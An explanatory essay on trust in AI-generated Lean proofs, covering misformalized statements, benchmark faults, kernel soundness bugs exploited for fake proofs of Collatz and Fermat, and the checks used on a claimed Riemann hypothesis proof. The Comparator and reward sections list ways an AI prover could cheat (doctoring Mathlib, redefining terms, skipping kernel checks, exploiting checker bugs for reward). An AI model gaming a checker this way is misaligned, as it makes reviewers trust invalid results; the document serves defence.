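Training on Lean's verdicts changes the model. AlphaProof, which trained only on complete proofs and disproofs, improved greatly this way. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) also used failed proofs, scoring the steps before the first error higher than those from the error onwards. This raised the miniF2F score of STP-Lean, a small prover, from 56.7% to 59.2% with 64 attempts per problem. On ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, the score rose from 17.2% to 18.6% with 32 attempts but did not improve with 64.

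Models trained this way get better at writing formal proofs. Neither experiment tested whether they also make fewer mistakes in ordinary prose, where Lean cannot catch them.

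## Can a checked proof prove the wrong statement?

A checked proof can prove the wrong statement because the kernel compares the proof only with the formal statement, not with the English sentence that the statement should express. A formal statement whose meaning differs from what its author or source intended is usually called a misformalization.

### Two small examples

If you subtract 1 from a number and add 1 again, you get the number back. One might write this in Lean as follows:

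```lean
theorem sub_add_one (n : ℕ) : n - 1 + 1 = n
```

In Lean, the natural numbers ℕ include 0, and subtraction on them stops at zero, so 0 − 1 is 0. For n = 0 the left side is therefore 1, and the statement is false. Replacing ℕ with ℤ, the integers, fixes it, and so does assuming that n is positive.

The same convention can make a false claim true. The inequality n − 5 ≥ 0 fails for the integer 3, but in Lean it holds for every natural number n.

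The second example has assumptions that contradict each other:

```lean
theorem anything (n : ℕ) (h₁ : n < 3) (h₂ : 5 < n) : n = 100 := by
  omega
```

A theorem might assume that a number n is both below 3 and above 5. No such number exists, and any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions. `omega`, an automated tactic for simple arithmetic, can therefore prove that n is 100, and it could also prove that n is 200. The proof is valid and needs no unusual axioms, but the theorem is empty because it applies to no number.

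A definition can hide an accidental contradiction in a theorem's assumptions. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a case from CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems. One problem involved the smallest period of a sequence, N, and its Lean version required that no number below N be a period. But 0 is a period of every sequence, since shifting a sequence by 0 places changes nothing. The assumptions were therefore impossible to satisfy, so a trivial proof was enough.

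If a misformalization is false, nobody can prove it, but a prover that also looks for disproofs may refute it and seem to have refuted the original statement. If it is empty or too weak, a prover may prove it and seem to have solved the original problem when it hasn't.

### Six kinds of mistake

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes the public collection that supplied the Lean statements for many of the tests on open problems. The collection has 7,559 statements, including 1,642 open conjectures. By the time of the paper, contributors had found and fixed 291 misformalizations, which the paper sorts into three levels.

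At the translation level, the informal source is accurate and explicit, but the Lean version misstates it. At the underspecified level, the source is accurate but leaves out something that experts take for granted. At the source level, the source itself is not what its author intended. The table lists the six types by level.

| Level | Type | Fixed cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | 9 (3%) | A misplaced bracket changes which expression a limit applies to |
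| Translation | Semantic | 103 (35%) | A definition overlooks how Lean represents polynomials |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | 140 (48%) | The Lean version omits a hypothesis that the source states |
| Underspecified | Implicit conventions | 23 (8%) | The source means "for all large N" and the Lean version covers every N |
| Source | Reporting | 15 (5%) | "At most" became "equal to" as people repeated the problem |
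| Source | Mathematical | 1 (0.3%) | The original question lacks a condition and is trivial without it |

In the polynomial example, the semantic error was in a definition meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as x + 1. The definition required the coefficient of every power of x to be odd, but in Lean x + 1 also has a coefficient of 0 for x², x³ and every higher power. Since 0 is even, no polynomial met the definition. The corrected definition checks only the powers up to the polynomial's degree.

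The one mathematical error was in the statement of Erdős Problem 728. The problem is to find numbers a, b and n such that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where a + b exceeds n by more than a multiple of log n. Taken literally, it has an easy answer, which is to set both a and b equal to n. The two products are then the same, and a + b exceeds n by n, which is far more than log n. The corrected version also limits how far a + b can exceed n.

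Translation errors make up 87% of the fixed cases, but the fixed cases include only mistakes that someone noticed. A Lean expert can find a misplaced bracket without knowing much about the problem, while finding a mistake in the source requires knowing what its author was trying to ask. Source mistakes may therefore be more common than the table suggests.

Formalization can also change the original question. In Erdős Problem 978, f is a polynomial of degree k with integer coefficients that doesn't factor into simpler ones. The question was whether, for infinitely many n, f(n) is (k − 2)-power-free, meaning that no (k − 2)th power of a prime divides it. Several attempts to state this question in Lean showed that it needed more conditions.

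For k = 3, the question is whether f(n) has no prime factors for infinitely many n. It can't, because f(n) would have to be 1 or −1, and a polynomial takes those values only finitely many times. Larger degrees have a different problem. For example, n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)(n + 4) + 8 has degree 5 and doesn't factor, but its value is never cube-free. Any five consecutive numbers include two consecutive even numbers, one of which is a multiple of 4, so 8 = 2³ divides the product and therefore the whole expression.

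The revised question is limited to k above 3 and not a power of two, and it excludes fixed divisors like the 8 in this example. These conditions also exclude n⁴ + 2, a case that people had wanted to include, because its degree is 4, a power of two. An older wording, preserved in primereboot's *Problem #978*, specifically includes the question of whether n⁴ + 2 has infinitely many values not divisible by the square of any prime.

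### What did Aristotle prove about Erdős 124?

In November 2025, Boris Alexeev gave the Lean statement of Erdős Problem 124 to Aristotle, which returned a complete proof. Published accounts disagree about whether the proof solved the right problem.

Erdős asked whether, given a few bases such as 3, 4 and 7, every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of different powers of them. The bases must be small enough to supply plenty of powers. Specifically, the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, must add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the fractions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1.

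The answer depends on whether 1 counts as a power. If it does, each base contributes a 1, and the available terms are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. Brown's criterion says that every whole number is a sum of such terms if no term exceeds the total of the earlier ones by more than 1. For example, 16 meets this condition because the terms before it add up to 26.

The general proof takes two lines. For any x above 1 and any base d, the powers of d below x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Adding these bounds over all the bases gives at least x − 1, so the next term x is at most one more than the sum of the smaller terms.

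In the harder version, the powers of each base d start at d or higher, and the bases must not all share a common factor. With bases 3, 4 and 7 and powers starting at d, the terms begin 3, 4, 7, 9, so Brown's criterion fails at the first term, and no sum of distinct terms equals 1, 2, 5 or 6.

Thomas Bloom of the Erdős problems website explained the history in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a thread on the Lean community's forum. Erdős and three co-authors asked the harder question in a 1996 paper. Aristotle solved the easier one, which Erdős alone asked in two problem collections in 1997. Bloom speculated that Erdős may have meant the harder version and written it down wrongly. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao as saying, more firmly, that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis and Aristotle had solved a weaker version.

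Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the Lean statement a misformalization and write that Aristotle exploited a formulation weaker than Erdős intended. But *Formal Conjectures* reports that, although the statement contained an unintended extra hypothesis, Aristotle's proof did not rely on it.

Both accounts can be right, because they concern separate discrepancies. The Lean statement had an extra hypothesis that the website's version lacked. This made the Lean statement weaker, but the proof never used the hypothesis, so deleting it leaves a valid proof of the problem on the website. The missing restriction on the powers was a difference between Erdős's own papers, and even a perfect translation of the 1997 wording would have lacked it. So Aristotle answered a question that Erdős did publish, and "misformalization" is the right word only if Erdős meant to ask something else, which no checker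 can determine.

Kevin Buzzard first responded in the thread by asking for someone who knew the Erdős problems to confirm the statement. Lean had already accepted the proof, so the remaining question was whether it proved the right statement.

### How often are translations wrong?

Hubert and colleagues found that the AI translator they built for AlphaProof correctly translated 60% of a set of IMO problems, but only 33.3% of those in combinatorics. That accuracy was good enough for training, but far too low for anyone who wanted to rely on the translated statements.

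Those figures date from 2024, and AI now helps translate research problems too. Most recent additions to the Formal Conjectures collection come from people using AI tools, and human reviewers check every one. In an audit of 100 statements from the collection, *Formal Conjectures* found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Seven had small changes in meaning but were at least as hard as the originals, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. At most two of the weaker statements had a trivial proof.

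These were the 100 problems on which h1 later scored 78, so misformalization can account for only a small part of that score. The 14% is not an error rate for AI translation, because people wrote the early statements by hand and all of them had been reviewed. About a third of the sample was also simple tests of definitions, which are easier to get right than research problems.

AI can both write translations and check them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave models 92 problems and asked whether each contained any of six kinds of error. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct, so a person would have to dismiss about three false alarms for each real error. It did worst at finding errors in the original problem statements. Newer models may do better.

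### Faults in the benchmarks

The same paper audits miniF2F and four other benchmarks for comparing Lean provers. The 13 released versions it covers contain 10,318 problems in total, though many problems appear in several versions. Automatic checks produced 4,833 warnings. Most flag something that may be harmless, such as a division in a statement that doesn't rule out zero as the divisor.

Lean confirmed a fault for 398 of the warnings. Half of these (199) were places where ProverBench, one of the five, assumed something as an axiom. In 79 other cases, the checks found specific numbers that make the statement false. Because of the duplicates, none of these totals gives the share of distinct problems that are faulty.

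Some problems were wrong in more than one way. A ProverBench problem gives a formula for the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. If u stands for y − 2x, the equation becomes u² − 3x² = 1, and the solutions come from u + x√3 = (2 + √3)^n. The source swapped u and x in this formula. The solution x = 0, y = 1, where u = 1, shows the mistake. It satisfies the correct formula with n = 0, but the left side of the swapped formula is √3, which is not a power of 2 + √3. The Lean version copied this error and added another by never specifying that u is y − 2x.

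A missing hypothesis isn't always a fault, however. One of the audit's main examples is a textbook exercise about a linear map T from a finite-dimensional space V. The task is to find a subspace U that meets the null space of T (the vectors that T sends to zero) only at zero, and that T maps onto its whole range. The Lean version omits "finite-dimensional", which Ammanamanchi and colleagues mistakenly describe as essential. The result holds in every vector space, because U can be any complement of the null space, and the axiom of choice, one of Lean's three standard axioms, guarantees that a complement exists. The Lean statement is more general than the exercise, so proving it also solves the exercise.

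Faulty statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems that were impossible to prove. Two small provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. In ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate problems, many of the faulty statements were too easy, and correcting them lowered the scores. The two effects can partly cancel, so a plausible overall score does not mean the problems are sound.

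### Provers as auditors

Proof attempts have become one of the best ways to find such errors. The maintainers of the Formal Conjectures collection regularly run AlphaProof and other provers on it, trying to prove and disprove each statement. When they look at the results, they mostly find misformalizations.

Moalla and colleagues had the same experience when h1, the simple loop described earlier, produced a short, valid disproof of a Lean statement labelled as the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture says, roughly, that a smooth four-dimensional space with the same general shape as a sphere must be a sphere.

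The Lean version left out the Hausdorff condition, which mathematicians normally require of smooth spaces and Mathlib treats as a separate assumption. The condition says that any two distinct points have neighbourhoods that do not overlap. A standard example that breaks it is a line with two separate points at position 0. Every neighbourhood of one overlaps every neighbourhood of the other, because both contain numbers very close to 0. Because the Lean version allowed spaces that break the condition, the disproof gives no information about the conjecture itself. Someone else corrected the statement at about the same time and added a Lean proof that the old version was false.

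Another statement in the collection, Erdős Problem 507, concerns the smallest triangle formed by points in a set. The Lean version allowed negative areas. It also let a triangle use the same point twice, which gives an area of 0.

Problems that ask for an answer allow a different kind of mistake. If the task is to find the smallest number with some property, a prover could give "the smallest number with that property" as its answer and then correctly prove that this equals itself. Moalla and colleagues do not count such proofs, and they rewrote some statements to prevent them. But no mechanical rule can decide in general whether an answer is informative.

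When a formal problem leaves its answer blank, the answer a prover fills in can change what the problem means. *Formal Conjectures* gives the example of a Lean problem that asks what 1 / 2 * 2 equals. If the prover enters 1 as a fraction, Lean treats the other numbers as fractions too, and the equation is true. The equation is also true if the prover enters 0 as a natural number, because Lean then uses natural-number division, which rounds 1 / 2 down to 0. The collection now fixes the type of number before anyone gives an answer.

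### What the precautions miss

Human review is the most direct precaution. Reviewers for the Formal Conjectures collection need to know both Lean and the relevant mathematics. Experts, including Mathlib's maintainers, also reviewed the first set of problems before its release. The audit of 100 statements still found 14 errors. A reviewer who knows a theorem well can still misread `n - 1` as ordinary subtraction, because it looks the same on the page.

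Testing definitions catches some errors that reviewers overlook. Contributors test a new definition by proving simple facts about it, and these supporting statements make up more than a third of the collection. The error in the definition of odd coefficients would have shown up as soon as someone tried to prove that x + 1 satisfies it. But tests cover only the cases that someone thought of, and a theorem can use correct definitions and still omit a hypothesis it needs.

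Trying to both prove and disprove a statement works well for finding errors that make it false or much too easy, but it depends on how good the prover is. AlphaProof went through the 100 audited statements ten times and disproved none of them, although at least four are impossible to prove as written. The method also misses errors that change a statement but leave it about as hard as the intended one. Half of the 14 errors in the audit were of this sort.

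People can also settle on the formal statement before anyone looks for a proof. Programs such as Comparator then confirm that the prover has not changed it, so someone who has proved slightly less than they hoped can't adjust the statement to match. According to *Formal Conjectures*, its existing statements served this purpose for the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and for a 2026 solution to the Hopf problem, an old question about the six-dimensional sphere.

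But a statement can be wrong from the start. The faulty Poincaré statement was in the collection before h1 disproved it, and so was the version of Erdős 124 with the extra hypothesis. An old statement deserves more trust mainly if people and provers have been testing it.

### Which Navier–Stokes problem?

Readers can misunderstand what someone has proved even when the statement is correct. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced the solution that the company's agents had found and translated into Lean. *Formal Conjectures* confirms that the theorem in the Lean proof is the one already in its collection, apart from technical changes such as notation, so it is very unlikely that anyone tailored the statement to the proof.

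The official problem, which Charles Fefferman wrote for the Clay Mathematics Institute, consists of four statements, and a proof of any one of them is a solution. Statements A and B say that a fluid that starts out moving smoothly continues to do so forever if no external force acts on it. C and D say that for some smooth starting motion and some smooth external force, the smooth motion breaks down. (A and C are about fluids that fill all of space, while B and D are about motion that repeats periodically in every direction.)

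OpenAI gave the different versions to separate groups of agents, and the successful group proved C and D. In its solution, the fluid starts at rest and a force sets it moving. The fluid forms a vortex that narrows and speeds up, and its velocity grows without limit in finite time, while the force remains smooth throughout.

A and C could both be true, because A applies only when there is no external force. Without the force, the fluid in OpenAI's example would stay at rest.

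The distinction is easy to overlook because, as Scientific American reports, most experts write the problem without the force, having assumed that if the motion can break down, the force makes no difference. Someone used to that version might hear that the Navier–Stokes equations "blow up" and think of a fluid moving on its own. The Lean proof leaves little doubt about C and D, but readers can't learn from it which of the four statements a headline refers to.

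The same ambiguity came up with the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Levent Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster proved that smooth motion can break down when an external force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's agents proved that smooth motion can break down without an external force. OpenAI acknowledged that Alpöge and Buckmaster had proved the forced case first, and pointed out that the two results are different theorems, though "blowup for the Euler equations" could describe either.

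## Can the checker itself be fooled?

Even when a theorem's formal statement is correct, a faulty checker can accept an invalid proof of it. Lean's kernel does the final check, but the people who wrote it can make mistakes. A soundness bug is a fault that lets a checker accept a proof of something false. One such bug can let the checker accept a proof of any statement, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

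Carneiro writes that nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its entire release history. For Lean 4, the developers extended that kernel to make it faster, adding built-in arithmetic on large numbers and direct support for more complicated data types. These extensions introduced some soundness bugs.

Kernel bugs remained rare until 2026. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, recalls a short spike that year, after AI models had become very good at finding bugs. The same thing happened with other proof assistants. People using Claude found seven kernel bugs in Rocq.

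### The case for several kernels

In March 2026 Leonardo de Moura argued that a bug in one kernel need not let an invalid proof through. Lean can export a proof to a file, and anyone can write a separate kernel to check that file. The main one is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. An invalid proof would have to pass every kernel run on it, and kernels written by different people are unlikely to share the same bug.

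Suppose an invalid proof has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing each of two kernels. If the kernels' faults are unrelated, the chance that it passes both is 1 in 100 million. If one kernel is a copy of the other, the chance stays at 1 in 10,000. For real kernels, it falls somewhere in between, because their developers implement the same rules and sometimes borrow each other's code. Multiplying the chances also assumes that nobody is looking for a proof that passes both.

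### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published what looked like a complete, AI-assisted Lean proof that the conjecture is false. Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted it, but the proof was invalid. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that it exploited two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel skipped a check on part of certain data type definitions. Nanoda made that check but had a bug elsewhere.

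Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the kernel bug, because the part of Lean that translates a user's code catches the mistake first. Triggering the bug required a program that sent a definition straight to the kernel. But according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the bug also affected Comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for proofs from untrusted sources.

Three days after Kumar's release, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short derivation of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later and released a corrected version the same day. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, which had been fixed about a week earlier, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof.

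The two bugs came to light within days of each other. Kumar thinks this was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner suggested that models strong enough to find such bugs had only just become available.

### Is a second kernel worth having?

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, responded on July 30 in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knows of no case where an independent checker caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Keeping proofs so that others can recheck them uses a lot of memory. He compares this to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find when the first car breaks down that the spare doesn't work either.

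Paulson also objects that systems that keep proof terms seem to put too much into the kernel, which leaves more places for bugs. Isabelle follows the LCF approach and doesn't need stored proofs, though he acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in it too. The Collatz case supports his complaint about kernel size, since the bug was in the kernel's handling of nested types, one of the extensions Carneiro lists.

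Two days later de Moura concluded the opposite, that independent checking still works, because the invalid proof needed separate bugs in two programs. But people who rely on it have to keep both programs up to date.

As argued in March, an exploit must defeat every kernel, but one did so in July. A second kernel therefore makes an invalid proof harder to produce but does not rule it out. Paulson's observation about the record is fair, though independent checkers may have had few invalid proofs to catch.

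The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists the kernel fixes that followed, which cover five soundness bugs and one possible one. Two of the five, including the Collatz bug, could let an invalid proof pass Comparator unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda. This is the developers' own analysis of bugs they already knew about, so it doesn't fully answer Paulson, who asked for a case where a second checker had caught something.

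Another of the five was a bug that Patrick Hulin had found earlier in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the bug did not affect Comparator. Lean 4.34.0 fixed three more soundness issues, which OpenAI had reported after tests in which AI attacked the system. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent used one of them to derive a contradiction in two separate ways.

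Different programs can also share a fault. Carneiro's own checker, Lean4Lean, had the Collatz bug too, because its code for these data types was ported from the official kernel. In late November 2026, the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, listed 36 checkers and tested them on 97 invalid proofs. Nine checkers each accepted between one and six of these proofs, and six of the nine accepted the same one. That much overlap would be very unlikely if their mistakes were unrelated, though some of the six appear to be versions of the same program.

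The official kernel and nanoda accepted none of the 97. That is encouraging, but the test suite is public and developers can fix any bugs it reveals, so a perfect score is only weak evidence that no undiscovered bugs remain.

### Proving a kernel correct

Breitner argues that the real solution is a checker with a proof of its own correctness. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes one called con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that one can interpret all the definitions as sets so that every accepted theorem is true. A contradiction is never true, so con-leche can't accept a proof of one.

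If it is valid, con-leche's correctness proof rules out programming mistakes in its checking code. The official Lean kernel checked that proof, so the guarantee still depends on the kernel. For the result to be wrong, though, the kernel would need a bug that happened to let through a faulty proof of this particular theorem.

The proof also assumes that the set theory it uses is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.

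The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could still have a bug. To guard against this, Breitner had AI translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. The two versions go through different compilers, which are unlikely to have the same bug.

Since version 4.35.0, Lean has come with four additional checkers (con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and Lean4Lean), and one command rechecks a project with all four and the official kernel. This adds little work. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, and people used it in November to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

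### A fault in the compiler

Some Lean proofs rely on more than the kernel. If a proof includes a long calculation, Lean can run it as compiled code and accept the answer instead of having the kernel work through it. This is much faster, but the proof then depends on the compiler being correct, along with any faster code used in place of a definition.

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits found a fault of this kind while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that the compiled version of one text-handling function could give a different result from the function's logical definition. Lean accepted both results, and Trail of Bits used the resulting contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, which Lean's editor marked with its usual ticks.

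The kernel was working correctly. It had accepted the compiled answer as an axiom, and the command `#print axioms` showed this by listing an axiom besides Lean's three standard ones. Lean's developers merged a fix for the most dangerous part of the fault about three hours after the report and corrected the rest within five days.

Lean's reference manual says that since version 4.29.0, these tactics have introduced a separate axiom for each compiled calculation. A reader can therefore find every result that the kernel accepted without checking. Anyone who accepts only the three standard axioms will reject the proof, even if they don't know about the fault.

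Large projects can automate this check. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes an AI formalization in quantum complexity theory that stops compiling if a monitored theorem depends on an unexpected axiom. A change to the project once loosened the list of expected axioms, which let an unfinished proof through. Another audit detected the change 14 minutes later. The repair restored the original list and supplied the missing proof.

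An axiom audit does not catch an unproved claim that appears as an assumption of the theorem. Suppose someone needs a difficult lemma P to prove Q. If they declare P as an axiom, the audit reports it. If they instead prove "if P, then Q", the list of axioms contains nothing unusual, but they haven't proved Q. The same project had openly moved one unproved premise into a theorem's assumptions this way, and relied on other checks and mathematical review to catch hidden cases.

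### What Comparator verifies

Lean's manual recommends different checks for honest and malicious proofs. An honest proof may contain mistakes, but its author is trying to produce a valid one. A malicious proof is designed to mislead the reader or exploit a bug. The manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, and for high-risk cases it recommends Comparator with external checkers.

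A user gives Comparator a trusted file containing the statement and an untrusted file containing the proof. Reservoir's *Comparator* describes the main steps:

1. It compiles each file in a sandbox, which restricts what the file's code can do to the rest of the computer, and exports the result.
2. It confirms that the theorem has the same statement in both files, and that every definition the statement uses is also the same.
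3. It confirms that the proof uses only axioms the user has permitted.
4. It runs the exported proof through Lean's kernel again from the beginning, and through nanoda if the user asks for this.

Adamczewski and Bloom used Comparator for FrontierMath Erdős and explain which kinds of cheating it prevents. An AI agent could change its own copy of Mathlib, but only its proof file leaves its machine. It could redefine a word in the conjecture to make the claim trivial, but step 2 would detect this. It could also turn off kernel checking while compiling its proof, but Comparator repeats the check.

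The user must still trust the sandbox, the operating system under it and Comparator itself. At least one of the kernels has to be correct about the proof. The trusted file must express the intended statement. The user must also not have compiled the untrusted proof earlier on the same machine, because the proof's code could have altered that file. If the file leaves an answer blank for the prover to fill in, someone has to review the answer, because Comparator would accept one that only restates the question.

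Xena noted on November 12 that nobody had yet systematically run the necessary tests on the Lean code in OpenAI's October release.

Even a perfect kernel depends on Lean's logic. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) compares this logic with ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, plus an axiom that infinitely many "inaccessible" sizes of infinity exist. It shows that both systems prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, so anyone who trusts that version of set theory has equal reason to trust Lean's logic on such statements.

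How much one has to assume about Lean's logic depends on the theorem, as *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* explains. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it were false, a finite calculation could confirm an exception, and Lean could turn that calculation into a proof that the conjecture is false. A Lean proof of the conjecture would contradict that proof. So a valid Lean proof of the conjecture would show that it is true, assuming only that Lean's logic is consistent.

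The Collatz conjecture requires a stronger assumption than consistency. A number whose sequence grew forever would be a counterexample, but no finite calculation could follow the whole sequence. A consistent logic could therefore prove the conjecture even if it were false, so one has to trust that Lean's logic proves only true statements of this kind.

### Why a long search makes a rare fault matter

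An AI system can make a huge number of attempts at one theorem, and people see only the attempt that the checker accepts. Even a small chance that the checker accepts an invalid proof can therefore matter.

Suppose each attempt is independent and produces a real proof with probability δ. With probability ε, it instead produces an invalid proof that the checker accepts. In N attempts one expects Nδ real proofs and Nε spurious ones, so the probability that an accepted proof is spurious is

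```
ε / (ε + δ)
```

The table uses an invented value, ε = 10^-8 (1 in 100 million), to show how the result depends on the difficulty of the theorem.

| Chance of a real proof per attempt (δ) | Chance that an accepted proof is spurious |
|---|---|
| 10^-4 | 0.01% |
| 10^-6 | 1% |
| 10^-8 | 50% |
| 0 (the statement is false) | 100% |

The checker is the same in every row. With δ = 10^-6, the calculation is 10^-8 / (10^-8 + 10^-6), which is just under 1%. A false statement has no real proof, so every accepted proof of it is spurious, however small ε is. A smaller ε only increases the average number of attempts before a spurious proof is accepted. With ε = 10^-8, a million attempts at a false statement have a 1% chance of producing an accepted proof, and 100 million attempts have a 63% chance.

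People usually don't know in advance whether a conjecture is true. Suppose they consider it equally likely to be true or false, and δ is 10^-6 if it is true. A search limited to a million attempts would produce an accepted proof 64% of the time if the conjecture is true and 1% of the time if it is false, so an accepted conjecture has about a 1.5% chance of being false. If the limit is 100 million attempts, acceptance is almost certain for a true conjecture and 63% likely for a false one, and the chance that an accepted conjecture is false rises to 39%.

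In practice ε changes. Repairs to the kernel lower it, while training can raise it if a model is rewarded for every accepted proof, including spurious ones. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in versions of Lean before 4.20.0 that let one tactic report success even though the kernel had not checked a finished theorem. A prover in training could learn to use such a tactic more often, so they recommend applying the strictest available checks before rewarding a proof.

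There is little sign that models exploit bugs in the checker on their own. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. But the deliberate searches of 2026 show that models can find such bugs, and Breitner would not have seen an exploit that nobody noticed.

Rechecking helps, and it takes little computing because only accepted proofs need it. If another kernel rejects 99 out of 100 spurious proofs, the 1% in the table falls to 0.01%. If the statement is false, every accepted proof is still spurious, but acceptance becomes a hundred times rarer. A rare fault in a checker therefore matters little for a routine lemma that a prover settles in a few attempts, and most for a famous conjecture that remains unproved after millions of attempts and may be false.

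## What did checking the Riemann hypothesis proof settle, and what did it leave to people?

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how regularly prime numbers occur. It concerns the zeta function, which for s above 1 is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s and so on. Mathematicians extend this function to every complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at every negative even number, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

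The zeros limit how far the number of primes up to x can be from a standard estimate. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and the estimate is 78,628, which is 130 too high. Lowell Schoenfeld proved in 1976 that, if the hypothesis is true, the error for any x above 2,657 is less than √x × ln x / (8π). For x = 1,000,000, that limit is about 550.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had presented the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July, released a Riemann hypothesis proof found with Claude. He published a four-page note and the Lean code, but no paper (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines of Lean*). According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres 2026), written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

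Alpöge's account is the only evidence of who contributed what. He had seen two quite different ideas work together in a much simpler problem, and he guided the search towards a situation in number theory where they might work together again. Claude then found and wrote most of the proof. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

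One of Claude's suggestions involved theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. To study the primes up to x, Claude proposed a chain of about √x theta lifts, or a million for x = 10^12. Both the analogy with theta lifts and the long chain seem to have begun as intuitions.

### The statement

The main theorem in Alpöge's code is Mathlib's own definition of the hypothesis, which Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, prints. An equivalent way to write it, where each arrow means "implies", is:

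```lean
∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → (¬∃ k : ℕ, s = -2 * (k + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

The Riemann hypothesis is that every complex number s where the zeta function is zero has real part 1/2, unless s is 1 or a negative even number (−2, −4, −6 and so on).

The details are right too. Since k can be 0, −2 × (k + 1) starts at −2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary one, which the condition s ≠ 1 makes irrelevant. The real part of s is a real number, so Lean treats 1 / 2 as a half and doesn't round it down to 0.

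One also has to trust the definition of `riemannZeta`, which people wrote well before Alpöge's proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project, which also proved Dirichlet's theorem. That theorem implies, for example, that infinitely many primes end in 7. Proving known theorems like this is a good test of the definition.

Few famous problems are as easy to state in Lean as the Riemann hypothesis. Kevin Buzzard noted on the Xena blog in November that one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. Stating the classification of finite simple groups requires about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the important ones.

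### A day of checks

Eight days before Alpöge's release, Buzzard listed four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the formal statement? Does it exploit a bug in Lean? Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, answered most of them within hours of the release. The table shows the main checks that had finished by 22:05 UTC that day.

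| Check | Result | Failure it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Compile the code | All 175,187 modules (files) compiled without errors | Missing or broken parts of the proof |
| Compare the Mathlib files with the official ones | Identical, byte for byte | A doctored copy of Mathlib, for example with a different zeta function |
| List the axioms | Only Lean's three standard ones | A `sorry` or an extra assumption declared as an axiom |
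| Replay every module through Lean's kernel | No rejections | Code that bypassed the kernel during compilation |
| Compare the theorems with a separate file that imports only Mathlib | All five main theorems matched | A theorem with the right name but a different meaning |
| Run separately written kernels | nanoda, con-leche and Lean4Lean accepted the proof | A bug found only in the official kernel |

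The compilation finished at 16:43 UTC, and the replay finished about an hour and a half later. Nanoda then checked the exported proof, a file of about 62 gigabytes, in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Con-leche, the checker with a proof of its own correctness, took just over three minutes on 64 threads.

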